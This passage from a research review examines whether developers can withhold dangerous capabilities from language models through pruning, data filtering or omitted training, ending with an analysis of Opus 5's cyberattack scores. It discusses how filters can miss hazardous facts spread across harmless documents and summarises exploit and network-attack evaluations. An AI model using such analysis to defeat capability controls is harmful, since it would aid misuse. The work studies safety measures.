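The number $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts in training. For example, if there are two neurons with two weights each, and the first has weights 3 and 4 while the second has only zeros, the penalty is $\sqrt{9+16} + 0 = 5$. If one neuron has the 3 and the other has the 4, and each neuron's other weight is zero, the penalty is $3 + 4 = 7$. Training therefore tends to concentrate the useful weights in a few neurons and push the weights of the others to zero, and the developer can then delete those other neurons.

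The third method is distillation, in a different sense from Drexler's. A small "student" network is trained to reproduce the output probabilities of a large "teacher" network. If the teacher assigns a handwritten digit a 90% probability of being a 4 and an 8% probability of being a 9, the student is trained on both numbers, which carry more information than the label "4" alone.

### What pruning achieved

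Michaud and colleagues began with small networks that had learned two separate families of parity tasks. They tried to keep the combined task from one family and remove the combined task from the other. The two skills often shared neurons. When they pruned as far as they could without losing the wanted skill for good, a little more training often brought back some of the unwanted skill too. How much came back depended heavily on the random numbers each network started with. With the group-lasso penalty, they could prune further, and the unwanted skill did not come back at any level of pruning.

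The next task was to recognise handwritten even digits. They started from a network with two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons each, which recognised all ten digits with 98.7% accuracy, and required each specialist to reach 97%. Pruning, with or without the group-lasso penalty, produced smaller specialists from less data than distillation or training from scratch. Only heavily pruned networks could reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

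For language models, the researchers chose the task of predicting the text of Python files. They pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, and trained what was left on more Python. This took much less data than training a model of the same size from scratch or distilling one from a larger Llama. Simple pruning followed by recovery training also worked better than the group-lasso penalty, which had been very effective on the parity networks.

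The researchers then removed parts of the language model at random. This did more damage at first than pruning by score, but the difference disappeared with further training. After about 5,400 steps, the model pruned by score matched the original's error of about 1.3, and the randomly pruned model had an error of 1.301.

They interpret this as a sign that the model's knowledge of Python is spread widely across its parts, but it could also be explained by poor targeting. They removed half the neurons and a fifth of the channels that carry information between layers, using scores that estimated the effect of removing each one. These scores tracked the true effect fairly well for neurons (a correlation of 0.80) but hardly at all for channels (0.05), so the "targeted" pruning of channels was not much better than random.

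The largest gap for safety is that Michaud and colleagues tested the pruned language models only on Python. A model that is good at Python and half its original size might still retain a lot of chemistry knowledge. Michaud and colleagues list the lack of other tests as a limitation, along with the simplicity of their pruning method.

The saving in data also depends on already having a general model. *Small LLMs* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared models based on Llama-3.1-8B, pruned with six methods, with new models of the same size. When the new models received only the training that the pruned models got after pruning, the pruned models did better, though their lead nearly vanished when 81% of the parameters were removed. The new models largely caught up when they were also trained on the data used for the original model. At 50% pruning, one method that removes whole channels averaged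 66.3% accuracy, against 67.5% for a new model trained on the full data. Methods that remove individual weights still kept a small lead in most cases.

All of Xu and colleagues' models were meant to be general. So were the small models described in *Ministral 3* (2026), which the French company Mistral made by repeatedly pruning a larger model and distilling from it. Pruning makes a model smaller, but whether the model also becomes narrower depends on which capabilities the developer tries to preserve and which others happen to remain.

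### What survives outside the chosen field

Some experiments on larger models do test this. They use mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small subnetworks called experts, and a router sends each piece of text to a few of them. Researchers can record which experts the router uses for mathematics, keep those, and delete the rest.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, has 256 experts in most of its layers. Dong, Peng and colleagues used 25 examples from a field to choose which half to keep (*Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, 2025). Across eight tests, each taken by a version pruned for that test's field, the average score fell only from 67.2% to 66.6%. When half the experts were deleted at random, with no retraining, the average was 17.4%. Random deletion did much more harm here than in the Python experiment,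 where further training had repaired the damage.

Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PreMoE*, also halved DeepSeek-R1's experts, and measured what their specialists could do elsewhere:

| Version | Mathematics | Coding | Graduate science | Broad knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 96.6% | 69.1% | 73.2% | 82.3% |
| Mathematics specialist | 97.6% | 58.5% | 59.1% | 62.8% |
| Coding specialist | 87.8% | 66.4% | 40.9% | 56.7% |

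These specialists are strong but not very narrow. The mathematics specialist kept about 85% of the full model's coding score, and the coding specialist could still do most of the mathematics. These scores would not reassure someone who had made the mathematics specialist to remove the ability to write exploits.

Which abilities a model loses also seems to be partly an accident of the method. Both teams made a science specialist from the same model by keeping half the experts. The coding score fell from 63% to 54% in Dong and colleagues' version, and from 69% to 8% in Pei and colleagues' version, which was tested on a slightly different edition of the same test. Neither team was trying to remove coding, and a developer could not have predicted the result by seeing that the model was still good at science.

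Even the 8% might be misleading, because a pruned model can fail without having lost the underlying skill. Martin and colleagues saw this when they cut GPT-OSS-20B down to a translator. Removing half its experts barely reduced quality, but removing seven-eighths made the model fail on every input. After further training on only 10,000 translated examples, that smaller model translated reasonably well again, scoring 0.747 on the test where the full model scored 0.830. They concluded that pruning had mostly disrupted the model's ability to carry out the task stably, for instance by causing endless loops or malformed answers. They did not test whether the translator could still do anything else. The out-of-field scores for DeepSeek-R1 come from models with no retraining, so some of the missing ability may be just as easy to restore.

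Deleting whole experts may also be too coarse a way to narrow a model. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) traces specialisation to particular neurons within and across experts, so deleting an expert can remove useful neurons along with useless ones.

### Removing one skill instead of keeping one

A developer can also prune a model to remove one skill and leave the rest. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) made an early attempt at this with language models in *Dissecting Language Models*. They divided each neuron's average activity on the unwanted material by its average activity on the material they wanted to keep, then removed the neurons with the highest ratios, 2% at a time.

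As a test, they tried to remove a model's coding ability while keeping its ability to handle general text. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, cutting accuracy on code by about 80% also cut accuracy on other text by about 20%. When they limited the loss on other text to 5%, accuracy on code fell by about 35%. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from ordinary text, as one would expect if related skills share neurons. Because of the cost, they did not check whether retraining would restore the coding ability.

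Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, found much sharper separation by looking at attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier parts of a text. They switched off random sets of heads, recorded how the model's score changed, and used a regression to identify which heads mattered. In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off the five most important of its 1,024 heads for mathematics lowered its score on school-level word problems by 41 percentage points, while its scores on four general tests fell by an average of one point. In one Qwen model, the mathematics score fell by 60 points. The drops in coding scores varied more, from 7 points in the smallest Llama model to 49 in another Qwen model.

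The five heads are necessary for a model's mathematical ability but not sufficient. When Bair and colleagues kept the important heads and switched off most of the others, performance was poor. This makes withholding a capability look easier than building a narrow system, because a developer can disable a skill by breaking something it depends on, but to isolate the skill they have to find and keep everything it depends on, including whatever the model uses to read the question and write a coherent answer.

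Dangerous knowledge was harder to locate than mathematics. Bair and colleagues used WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and none of their methods lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by much. In two smaller Llama models, switching off a single attention head lowered the score to about the level of guessing. But scores on a general knowledge test with the same format fell just as far, so the head probably helps the model answer multiple-choice questions in that format. A developer who looked only at the WMDP score might have believed that switching off the head had removed the hazardous knowledge.

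These experiments find skills after training has already arranged them, whereas localisation acts while the model is still learning.

### One ability or many

Michaud and colleagues end by asking whether a model's generality comes from a large collection of separate, task-specific mechanisms or from a single unified algorithm. If the mechanisms are separate, it should be possible to move the relevant ones into a small specialized model. A narrow system as strong as a general one could be much harder to make if there is a single algorithm, because the narrow system would need that same algorithm.

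Pei and colleagues ranked the experts in DeepSeek-R1 by how useful they were for mathematics, science and coding. The three fields shared only 4% to 16% of their two most useful experts in each layer, but 80% to 86% of their top 128. The model seems to have a large common core and a small number of specialised parts. A specialist made by deleting half the experts keeps most of that core, which may be why the mathematics version could still write code.

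## How far does general ability carry over to fields left out of training?

If most of a model's skills draw on a large shared core, as the overlap among DeepSeek-R1's experts suggests, a model that does well in one field should usually do well in others. Test scores mostly support this. Epoch AI, a research group, measured how similarly about 15 benchmarks (standard tests) ranked AI models, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. The median was 0.73 across all pairs of tests, 0.79 for pairs from the same field, and 0.68 even for pairs from different fields, such as mathematics and coding.

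This pattern could come from transfer, or from developers training each new model on more of everything. A field left out of training would still improve in the first case but would fall behind in the second. The scores of finished models look much the same either way.

### One number that predicts most scores

Researchers usually measure this agreement with principal component analysis. They find the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most differences between models, then a second sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. If the first sum, or factor, explains 90% of the variance (a measure of how widely the scores spread), one number per model is enough to closely approximate the whole table of results.

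Two papers from 2024 made the idea familiar in AI. Ruan and colleagues reduced existing models' scores on standard tests to a few numbers and used those to predict results on other tasks, a method they called "observational scaling laws". *Safetywashing* applied a similar method to safety tests and found that many of them largely tracked general capability.

More recent analyses differ in the models and tests they cover. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, used major releases from the large AI companies. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected published scores of leading models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ran their own tests on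 smaller open models.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variance explained by first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 42 | 4 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 61 | 24 | 70% |

In human intelligence testing, the first factor typically explains 40% to 60% of the variance in scores. The two highest figures in the table come from only four or five tests, though, and scores on a few similar tests can easily correlate strongly.

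Zeng and Papailiopoulos also have better evidence than their row shows. Their full collection covers 84 models and 133 tests, but only 23.3% of the possible scores exist, so they could run the standard analysis only on small complete subsets. On the full collection, they hid some known scores and predicted them from the rest. Their predictions were best when they used two numbers to describe each model, with a median error of about 4.6 points. All 133 tests had positive weights on the first factor, including CyberGym, which measures how well AI agents reproduce known flaws in software. Models that are better in general therefore tend to be better at a skill quite close to writing exploits.

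Epoch AI bases its Capabilities Index, a single score for each model, on the same regularity. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which they fitted to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

This is the curve from testing theory again, where $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, and $D_b$ and $\alpha_b$ are the difficulty and slope of test $b$. On tests with more than 40 scores, this single capability number per model accounted for 81% of the variation on average.

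### What the common factor leaves out

The formula's errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and worse than predicted on a test that used images. Google's Gemini models did the reverse.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used only tests from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. It found that one common factor explained about half the variance in scores. A second factor, barely distinguishable from noise, had positive weights on tests of agents that operate computers and negative weights on tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values on this second factor were all Anthropic's Claude models. Epoch AI thinks this reflects Anthropic's priorities, which would mean that developers can shift a model's strengths in a chosen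 direction, at least a little.

*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) offers more evidence of such leeway. Across 34 models from 10 companies, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, had a correlation of 0.72 with scores on a graduate-level science test. But each extra point in coding came with 1.15 extra points in science among Google's releases and only 0.23 among DeepSeek's. These slopes are based on four to ten models per company, so they could easily change.

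Improvement over time also inflates the common factor. A model from 2025 outscores one from 2023 on nearly every test, so scores on any two tests will correlate across a list that contains both models. When Krakauer removed the average improvement over time from each test, the share explained by the first factor fell from 90% to 77%, so most of the common factor remained.

The factor looks weaker among the strongest models. Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, calculated an effective number of dimensions,

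$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the amount of variance that factor $i$ explains. Six unrelated tests would give 6, and six tests of exactly the same thing would give 1. For 458 open models on six tests the result was 1.88, and for the better half of those models it was 2.86. On 31 much more varied tests, 49 leading models gave about 7. Some of this is to be expected, because models of similar overall strength differ mainly in other ways. It doesn't follow that a particular skill has stopped depending on general ability.

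The strongest models do have odd gaps. Bengio and colleagues described capabilities in early 2026 as "jagged", with systems that answered expert-level science questions but struggled to count objects in a picture. Also, every analysis here compares general models with one another. A highly specialised model can be very capable in its own field and still score low on Epoch AI's index, as Epoch AI points out. AlphaFold, for example, couldn't attempt most of the tests.

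### How a withheld capability can rise without training

A simple formula helps to show why the cause of the agreement matters. It is only an illustration, and all the numbers are invented:

$$\text{score}_f = c_f + d_f\,G + T_f$$

$G$ is the model's general ability. For each field $f$, $c_f$ is a constant, $d_f$ is how strongly the field depends on general ability, and $T_f$ is the effect of training in that field. Suppose a developer releases three generations of a model, with general ability of 20, 40 and 60, and never trains any of them on exploits or pathogens.

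| Field | $c_f$ | $d_f$ | $T_f$ | First generation | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programming | 5 | 0.8 | 20 | 41 | 57 | 73 |
| Writing exploits | 5 | 0.6 | 0 | 17 | 29 | 41 |
| Details of pathogens | 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 7 | 9 | 11 |

The exploit score more than doubles while its training term stays at zero. If training on exploits added 20 points, a first-generation model with that training would score 37, less than the third-generation model scores without it. Each generation adds 12 points (0.6 × 20), so leaving out the training delays the capability by 20/12, or about 1.7 generations. Each generation adds only 2 points for pathogen details, so leaving out training worth 20 points would delay that capability by ten generations.

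Real scores flatten out near zero and near the maximum, so they don't rise in a straight line. A more serious problem is that the terms overlap. Training in ordinary programming may raise $G$, but it may also count as exploit training, because it teaches how to find bugs, which is the first step in exploiting them.

Published scores are also not enough to determine $d_f$. Developers usually raise $G$ and $T_f$ together, so the correlation between general ability and scores in a field partly reflects the effect of field training. A developer who relied on such correlations might expect more transfer than occurs.

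Zhang and colleagues partly avoided this problem by giving every model the same preparation. Before each of their 24 tests, they fine-tuned all 61 models on training questions for that test, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models. Model rankings then became much more consistent across tests, and the first factor's share rose from 70% to 86%. Among Alibaba's Qwen models, it reached 93%. Differences in $T_f$ had obscured how closely the scores followed $G$.

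This is a problem for anyone who withholds a capability only by not training on it. A low score may show only that the model is unprepared, and if the results carry over to withheld capabilities, the models with the most general ability will do best once someone prepares them all equally. But the tests covered ordinary subjects such as reading, common sense and school mathematics, no model had more than 14 billion parameters, and the researchers had not removed any subject from the models' pretraining.

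### What training in one field does to others

Experiments can separate causes that published scores mix together. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) took Qwen3-14B-Base, a model that had only been pretrained, and trained it further on mathematics alone. They trained one version by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers, and another to imitate worked solutions that a larger model had written.

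| Test | Before | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 13.0% | 55.7% | 52.0% |
| Coding | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% |
| Planning | 10.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| Health-care exams | 37.6% | 40.2% | 34.8% |
| Following instructions | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the coding score by 11 points and the science score by 15, although the training included no coding or science. The very large gain in planning overstates the improvement in ability, because the original model was probably failing to give answers in a usable form. It scored 10.7% on true-or-false and multiple-choice questions, well below what guessing would achieve.

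Imitation improved mathematics nearly as much as reinforcement learning did, but it damaged coding and instruction-following. Huan and colleagues think this is because imitation pulls the model towards another model's way of writing, while reinforcement learning works with answers the model produces itself. On mathematics problems, imitation shifted the model's internal activity by 19.2 on their measure, compared with 8.5 for reinforcement learning. They also tested more than 20 existing reasoning models, and most of those that did well in mathematics had not carried the gains over to other fields.

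Even with reinforcement learning, the result depends on the starting model. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gave identical mathematics training to Qwen3 and Google's Gemma-3, and on many tests outside mathematics one model improved while the other got worse. Adding coding problems to Qwen3's training improved its coding but not its performance in every field. These findings are a reason for caution about the favourable results, several of which come from Qwen models.

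Training on mathematics seems to help coding more than training on code helps mathematics. *ROSS* (2026) describes a way to retrain a model on answers it generated earlier. A Qwen3.6 model retrained only on mathematics answers improved on every coding and instruction-following test. A version retrained only on code answers lost 1.8 points on one mathematics competition and gained 1.6 and 2.7 on two others. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) found the same asymmetry in models trained to pick the best of several answers. The paper suggests that code gives a noisier training signal, because a program with a bug can still pass a limited set of checks.

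How much ability carries over also depends on the field used for training. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), researchers trained specialist models in mathematics, general coding, database queries and general reasoning, then calculated a statistical lower limit on each model's accuracy in the other three fields. This limit was higher than the original model's in 9 of the 12 combinations. Training on mathematics helped the other fields most, and training on database queries worsened performance in mathematics.

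Training in one field can also do little for performance in another. *When Domains Interact* (2026) tested training on mathematics, science, logic problems and puzzles. Only models trained on logic problems reached about 97% on the logic test, while models trained in other fields mostly stayed near 30%. Training on anything except puzzles brought little or no improvement on the puzzle test. The suggested explanation is that pretraining contained few problems of these kinds.

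That explanation also fits some of the most striking successes. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests, with a separate model grading the replies, improved mathematics and coding almost as much as training on mathematics did. The chat training probably made the model better at using mathematics it had already learned in pretraining, since chat seems unlikely to teach a model algebra.

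Work on AI agents has found similar results. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a Chinese coding model, on 1,700 tasks that require many steps. Its scores rose by 4.7 to 20 points on six outside tests. In one of these, which involved building projects over several hours, far longer than anything in the training, the model completed 5 of 20 projects, up from 1. The original model already had most of the knowledge it needed, and the training gave it "a way of finishing work" that carried over to the tests.

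So a developer who keeps exploits out of post-training but leaves them in pretraining shouldn't count on the exploit score staying low, because better post-training in permitted fields may bring the ability out. If pretraining contained little about a subject, as seems to have been the case for the logic problems, post-training has less to bring out.

### Facts that no document states

Leaving a subject out of pretraining takes more than deleting the documents about it, because a model can combine information from many of the remaining documents. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, meaning that the model draws a conclusion from its training data without having the relevant documents in its context when it answers.

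In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on statements of the distances between well-known cities and a city identified only by a meaningless code name. The city was Paris, but none of the statements named it. After fine-tuning, the model could identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it without writing out any intermediate reasoning.

The information was spread across separate statements. If a city lies 340 kilometres from London, it lies on a circle around London. A distance from Madrid narrows this to the two points where two circles cross, and a distance from Berlin picks one of them. Each statement is harmless on its own, and a filter that looked for the word "Paris" would have let them all through.

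The same could happen with hazardous subjects. One paper might report that a certain change makes a protein more stable, another that the protein helps a virus enter cells, and a third that stability limits how long the virus survives outside the body. A reviewer who read them separately could reasonably approve all three. A filter would have to assess what documents imply together to catch the combination, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of documents.

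Nobody knows how much this matters in practice. Treutlein and colleagues found the ability unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complicated structures. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say it is unclear whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved, and whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. If they do, a filter that worked for one generation of models might fail for the next.

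Even a very good model can infer only what the remaining data determine. Much of biology, like Drexler's Chinese dictionary, can't be worked out from other knowledge. For example, people learn in the laboratory what temperature a particular strain grows best at, or which step of a procedure usually goes wrong. If every document that bears on such a fact is gone, the model can only guess.

### Facts compared with reasoning

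This suggests that specific facts should be easier to withhold than reasoning or planning, because a model has to get a fact from somewhere but can learn to reason from material on almost any subject.

Huan and colleagues' results partly support this. Mathematics training added 11 points in coding but only 2.6 on the health-care exams, which depend heavily on remembered facts. Zhou and colleagues found a similar split in their ability profiles.

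The science test requires specialist knowledge as well as reasoning, yet the score rose by 15 points after training that contained no science. The model probably already had many of the facts and became better at applying them. Although reasoning training can't supply missing facts, it can make stored ones more useful. A low score on a hazardous subject is therefore little reassurance if the model has the facts in its parameters but reasons badly about them.

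The logic problems are evidence against the other half of the distinction, that reasoning carries over. They test little besides reasoning, yet training in mathematics and science helped very little with them. Perhaps what people call reasoning is partly a collection of habits suited to particular kinds of problem. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, imitation training on mathematics improved Qwen3 on knowledge tests but harmed it in most other areas, the opposite of what we would expect if reasoning carried over and knowledge did not.

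A better guide is probably how much of a task depends on material the permitted training leaves out. Writing an exploit requires reading code, forming a hypothesis about a bug, testing it and trying again after a failure. A developer who wants a good programming assistant will train all of these skills, leaving out a fairly small amount of specialist technique. Making a dangerous pathogen depends more on biological detail and laboratory skill, which a developer could leave out without weakening a programming assistant, although this would weaken a biology assistant. Leaving material out of training should therefore work better against pathogens than against exploits.

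### Many skills or one algorithm

The measurements bear on Michaud and colleagues' question of whether models rely on separate mechanisms or a single algorithm. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that one ability. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes its own work, and scores rise together only because customers want models that do everything and developers pay for the work.

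In the deep world, withholding capabilities would work poorly. Models would keep improving in a field left out of training as they improved in others, perhaps a generation or two behind, and a little fine-tuning would close most of the gap. In the contingent world, models would stay weak in a neglected field. The danger would come from developers who trained models in that field, either deliberately or by accident as part of something else.

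Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent view. Anthropic put great effort into coding agents, but this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on training tasks for particular industries, which would make less sense if general ability already covered those industries. Epoch AI admits that this is weak evidence, since the spending would also make sense if specialised training transferred well.

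The results from Zhang and colleagues favour the deep view, because one factor explained nearly all the variation in scores once all the models had the same preparation. But that factor may not reflect a shared mechanism. Krakauer notes that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, which could make their scores in different fields rise together even if every skill were separate. A model given twice as much of this text is trained on more chemistry and more law, and it improves at both without either one helping the other. If that is the main cause, filtering chemistry out of the training text would keep a model from learning it.

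In the controlled experiments, training in mathematics improved coding, so the skills aren't fully separate. But they don't seem to come from a single algorithm either, because a model trained in mathematics and science still scored only about 30% on logic problems. Many skills seem to draw on a broad base from pretraining, some much more than others. A sharper test would leave one field out of a leading model's training, let everything else improve, and see whether ability in that field kept pace. Anthropic came close to running that test when it left cyberattack training out of a Claude model.

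## What happened when a developer left cyberattack training out of a leading model?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 after deliberately leaving cybersecurity tasks out of its training. The model was still far better at attacking software than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. On one test it produced 99 complete exploits, compared with 2 for Opus 4.8. It was weaker than Mythos 5, mainly at turning a flaw into a working attack. Anthropic reserves Mythos 5 for vetted organisations.

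### What Anthropic left out

Anthropic had already tried to limit the cyber capabilities of Opus 4.7, which it released in April 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*, the company experimented during training with ways to "differentially reduce" these capabilities, or lower them more than the model's other abilities. Opus 4.7 was weaker at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview, an early model in the Mythos line. But Opus 4.7 was also less capable overall, so its lower cyber ability doesn't show that the experiment worked.

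Anthropic took the simpler course of leaving out cyberattack training with Opus 4.8 in May and Opus 5 in July. It wrote in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that it "intentionally avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks", as it had with Opus 4.8. In the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, which describes the tests run before release, Anthropic attributes the model's cyber skill to general improvements.

The word "tasks" suggests that Anthropic made the omission in post-training. Anthropic's description of the pretraining data mentions filtering, but not the removal of material about security. Opus 5 was therefore probably trained on a good deal of text about hacking, but not on hacking tasks. If so, better post-training in permitted fields could have helped it use that knowledge, as mathematics training did for science in Huan and colleagues' experiment.

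### How far the scores rose

Anthropic switched off its filters and compared the models on several tests, including these four:

- **ExploitBench** uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives a flawed version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and tries to write an exploit. A complete exploit lets an attacker run any code they choose.
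- **OSS-Fuzz** covers about 830 entry points in 228 open-source projects. The model has to find a flaw without hints and then develop an attack. It earns 0.2 for crashing the program and 1.0 for taking control of what the program does next.
- **Firefox 147** starts from crashes that an earlier Claude model found in that version of the browser. The model has to turn one into an exploit that copies a secret, in a test environment without some of the browser's usual protections.
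- **CyScenarioBench**, from the security company Irregular, requires a whole attack in several stages, on a network with defensive monitoring and simulated employees. Anthropic used nine of its challenges.

One way to compare the results is to ask how much of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 was gone by Opus 5:

$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{Opus 5} - \text{Opus 4.8}}{\text{Mythos 5} - \text{Opus 4.8}}$$

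Anthropic doesn't publish this number, but it follows from the scores. For ExploitBench it is (99 − 2) ÷ (132 − 2), or about 75%.

| Test and measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any score | 38.5% | 79.4% | about 80% | 99% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
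| Firefox 147, complete exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 | 55% |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

The strongest evidence of transfer is the rise in scores from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, because Anthropic avoided cyber training for both. Something else must have raised them, and Opus 5 was much better at most things, especially long coding tasks. In the invented example, the model's exploit score also rose with its general ability, but more gradually.

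Complete exploits may have risen so suddenly partly because each one takes many steps. If an exploit takes ten steps, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time will complete about 3% of its exploits, and a model that gets each right 90% of the time will complete about 35%. ExploitBench measures intermediate progress with 16 "flags". In the runs where the benchmark's own software prompted the models to keep trying, the average number of flags per attempt rose from 5.56 to 10.14. That is less than double, while the number of complete exploits rose almost fiftyfold. A developer who counted only complete exploits would have had very little warning from Opus 4.8.

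General ability may not explain the whole increase. Anthropic says that it did not "deliberately" train Opus 5 on cyber tasks, but it may have done so accidentally. For example, the training data included text generated by other models, and some of that text could have contained security work. Anthropic may also have kept some of the Opus 4.7 reductions in Opus 4.8 and then dropped them for Opus 5.

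The percentages in the last column are rough. The 31% compares 4 successes with 13, among hundreds of targets, and the 41% is based on nine challenges. The percentages also depend on the measure used. On ExploitBench, Opus 5 closed 87% of the gap in average flags but 75% of the gap in complete exploits.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but substantially worse at exploiting them. The OSS-Fuzz results fit this conclusion, since the two models scored on almost the same share of targets but Mythos 5 produced three times as many complete exploits. The near tie at 80% could also mean that both models had found most of what the test let them find, which would hide any remaining difference. Anthropic had already dropped another test, CyberGym, because the best models scored close to the maximum.

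Anthropic also cites the Firefox results as evidence that Opus 5 is good at finding flaws, because it made at least partial progress in 87.2% of attempts, compared with 90.0% for Mythos 5. This evidence is less convincing because the test supplies the crashes. To earn partial credit, a model must gain control over a register, one of the processor's small stores of data, and by then it has already begun to exploit the flaw.

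In the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 produced complete exploits in 13% of the attempts that made some progress (22 of 172), Opus 5 in 60% (131 of 218), and Mythos 5 in 98% (221 of 225). The difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 was almost entirely in the later steps.

One likely reason for the uneven gains is that ordinary programming often involves working out why a program crashes, but rarely involves taking over the program and getting past the protections meant to prevent that.

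The overlap with programming also makes it hard to tell exactly what Anthropic withheld, because the company doesn't define "cyber tasks". An exercise in finding and fixing a memory error could count as security training or as ordinary debugging. Anthropic treats searching source code for flaws as a normal part of software development and lets all Opus 5 users do it, but blocks requests to write exploits. If it made the same distinction in training, Opus 5 may have had plenty of practice at finding flaws.

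### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found much less difference between Opus 5 and the Mythos models. It tested early versions of Opus 5 on three simulated computer networks and judged that they performed similarly to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview.

The first network, "The Last Ones", imitates that of a company. Opus 5 completed the entire attack in 8 of 10 attempts, comparable to the Mythos models. "Doing Life" is a similar network with some basic defences, such as antivirus software on every machine. No model had completed it by then. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one step further than either Mythos model, but it was less consistent in the later stages and completed fewer steps on average.

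"Cooling Tower" imitates an industrial control system, and only Mythos Preview had completed it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Opus 5 did not complete it, but on average it finished more steps than Mythos 5. Oddly, Mythos 5 did worse here than the older Mythos Preview, which suggests that results on a single network can vary for reasons unrelated to overall skill.

The weaknesses in these networks may explain why Opus 5 did so well. AISI builds in problems that are common in real organisations, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An attacker can make a lot of progress with known techniques, careful records and persistence. Training on long programming tasks probably improves a model's record-keeping and persistence, and it can learn many of the techniques from ordinary internet text.

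CyScenarioBench also tests attacks with many stages, yet Opus 5 was well behind Mythos 5 on it. The defences may account for some of this, because CyScenarioBench has monitoring that responds to the attacker, while AISI's networks only record suspicious activity. CyScenarioBench has just nine challenges and AISI has three networks, so chance could also explain the disagreement.

AISI concluded that Opus 5 could attack small company networks with weak security once it had gained access to them. It drew no strong conclusion about industrial systems, and noted that its test networks are small and have no people defending them. For a developer worried about misuse, the finding about small companies probably matters more than the model's shortfall in browser exploits, because a criminal breaking into a poorly defended office may not need a new exploit for Chrome.

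The Mythos models are also a high standard to compare against, so a model can be well behind Mythos 5 and still be dangerous. Epoch AI called Mythos Preview "a big jump in AI's ability to exploit code weaknesses", and Mythos 5 scored modestly higher.

### Did leaving out the training hold Opus 5 back?

Opus 5's weaker performance than Mythos 5 at writing exploits would be good evidence that withholding cyber training helped if Mythos 5 had received that training and the two models were otherwise alike. They seem to have had similar general ability. Anthropic combines many test results into an index based on Epoch AI's, and Opus 5 scored 162.1 to Mythos 5's 161.3, a difference well within the margin of error. Opus 5 also beat every other model on Frontier-Bench, which tests practical coding. If exploit writing depended only on general ability and coding skill, Opus 5 should have matched Mythos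 5.

Cyber training is the obvious candidate for the missing ingredient, but it is unclear whether Mythos 5 had any. The description of training in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 covers web data, filtering and "substantial post-training and fine-tuning", but does not mention whether cyber tasks were included. Anthropic does point out that it left them out for Opus 5, which is weak evidence that it treated the Mythos models differently.

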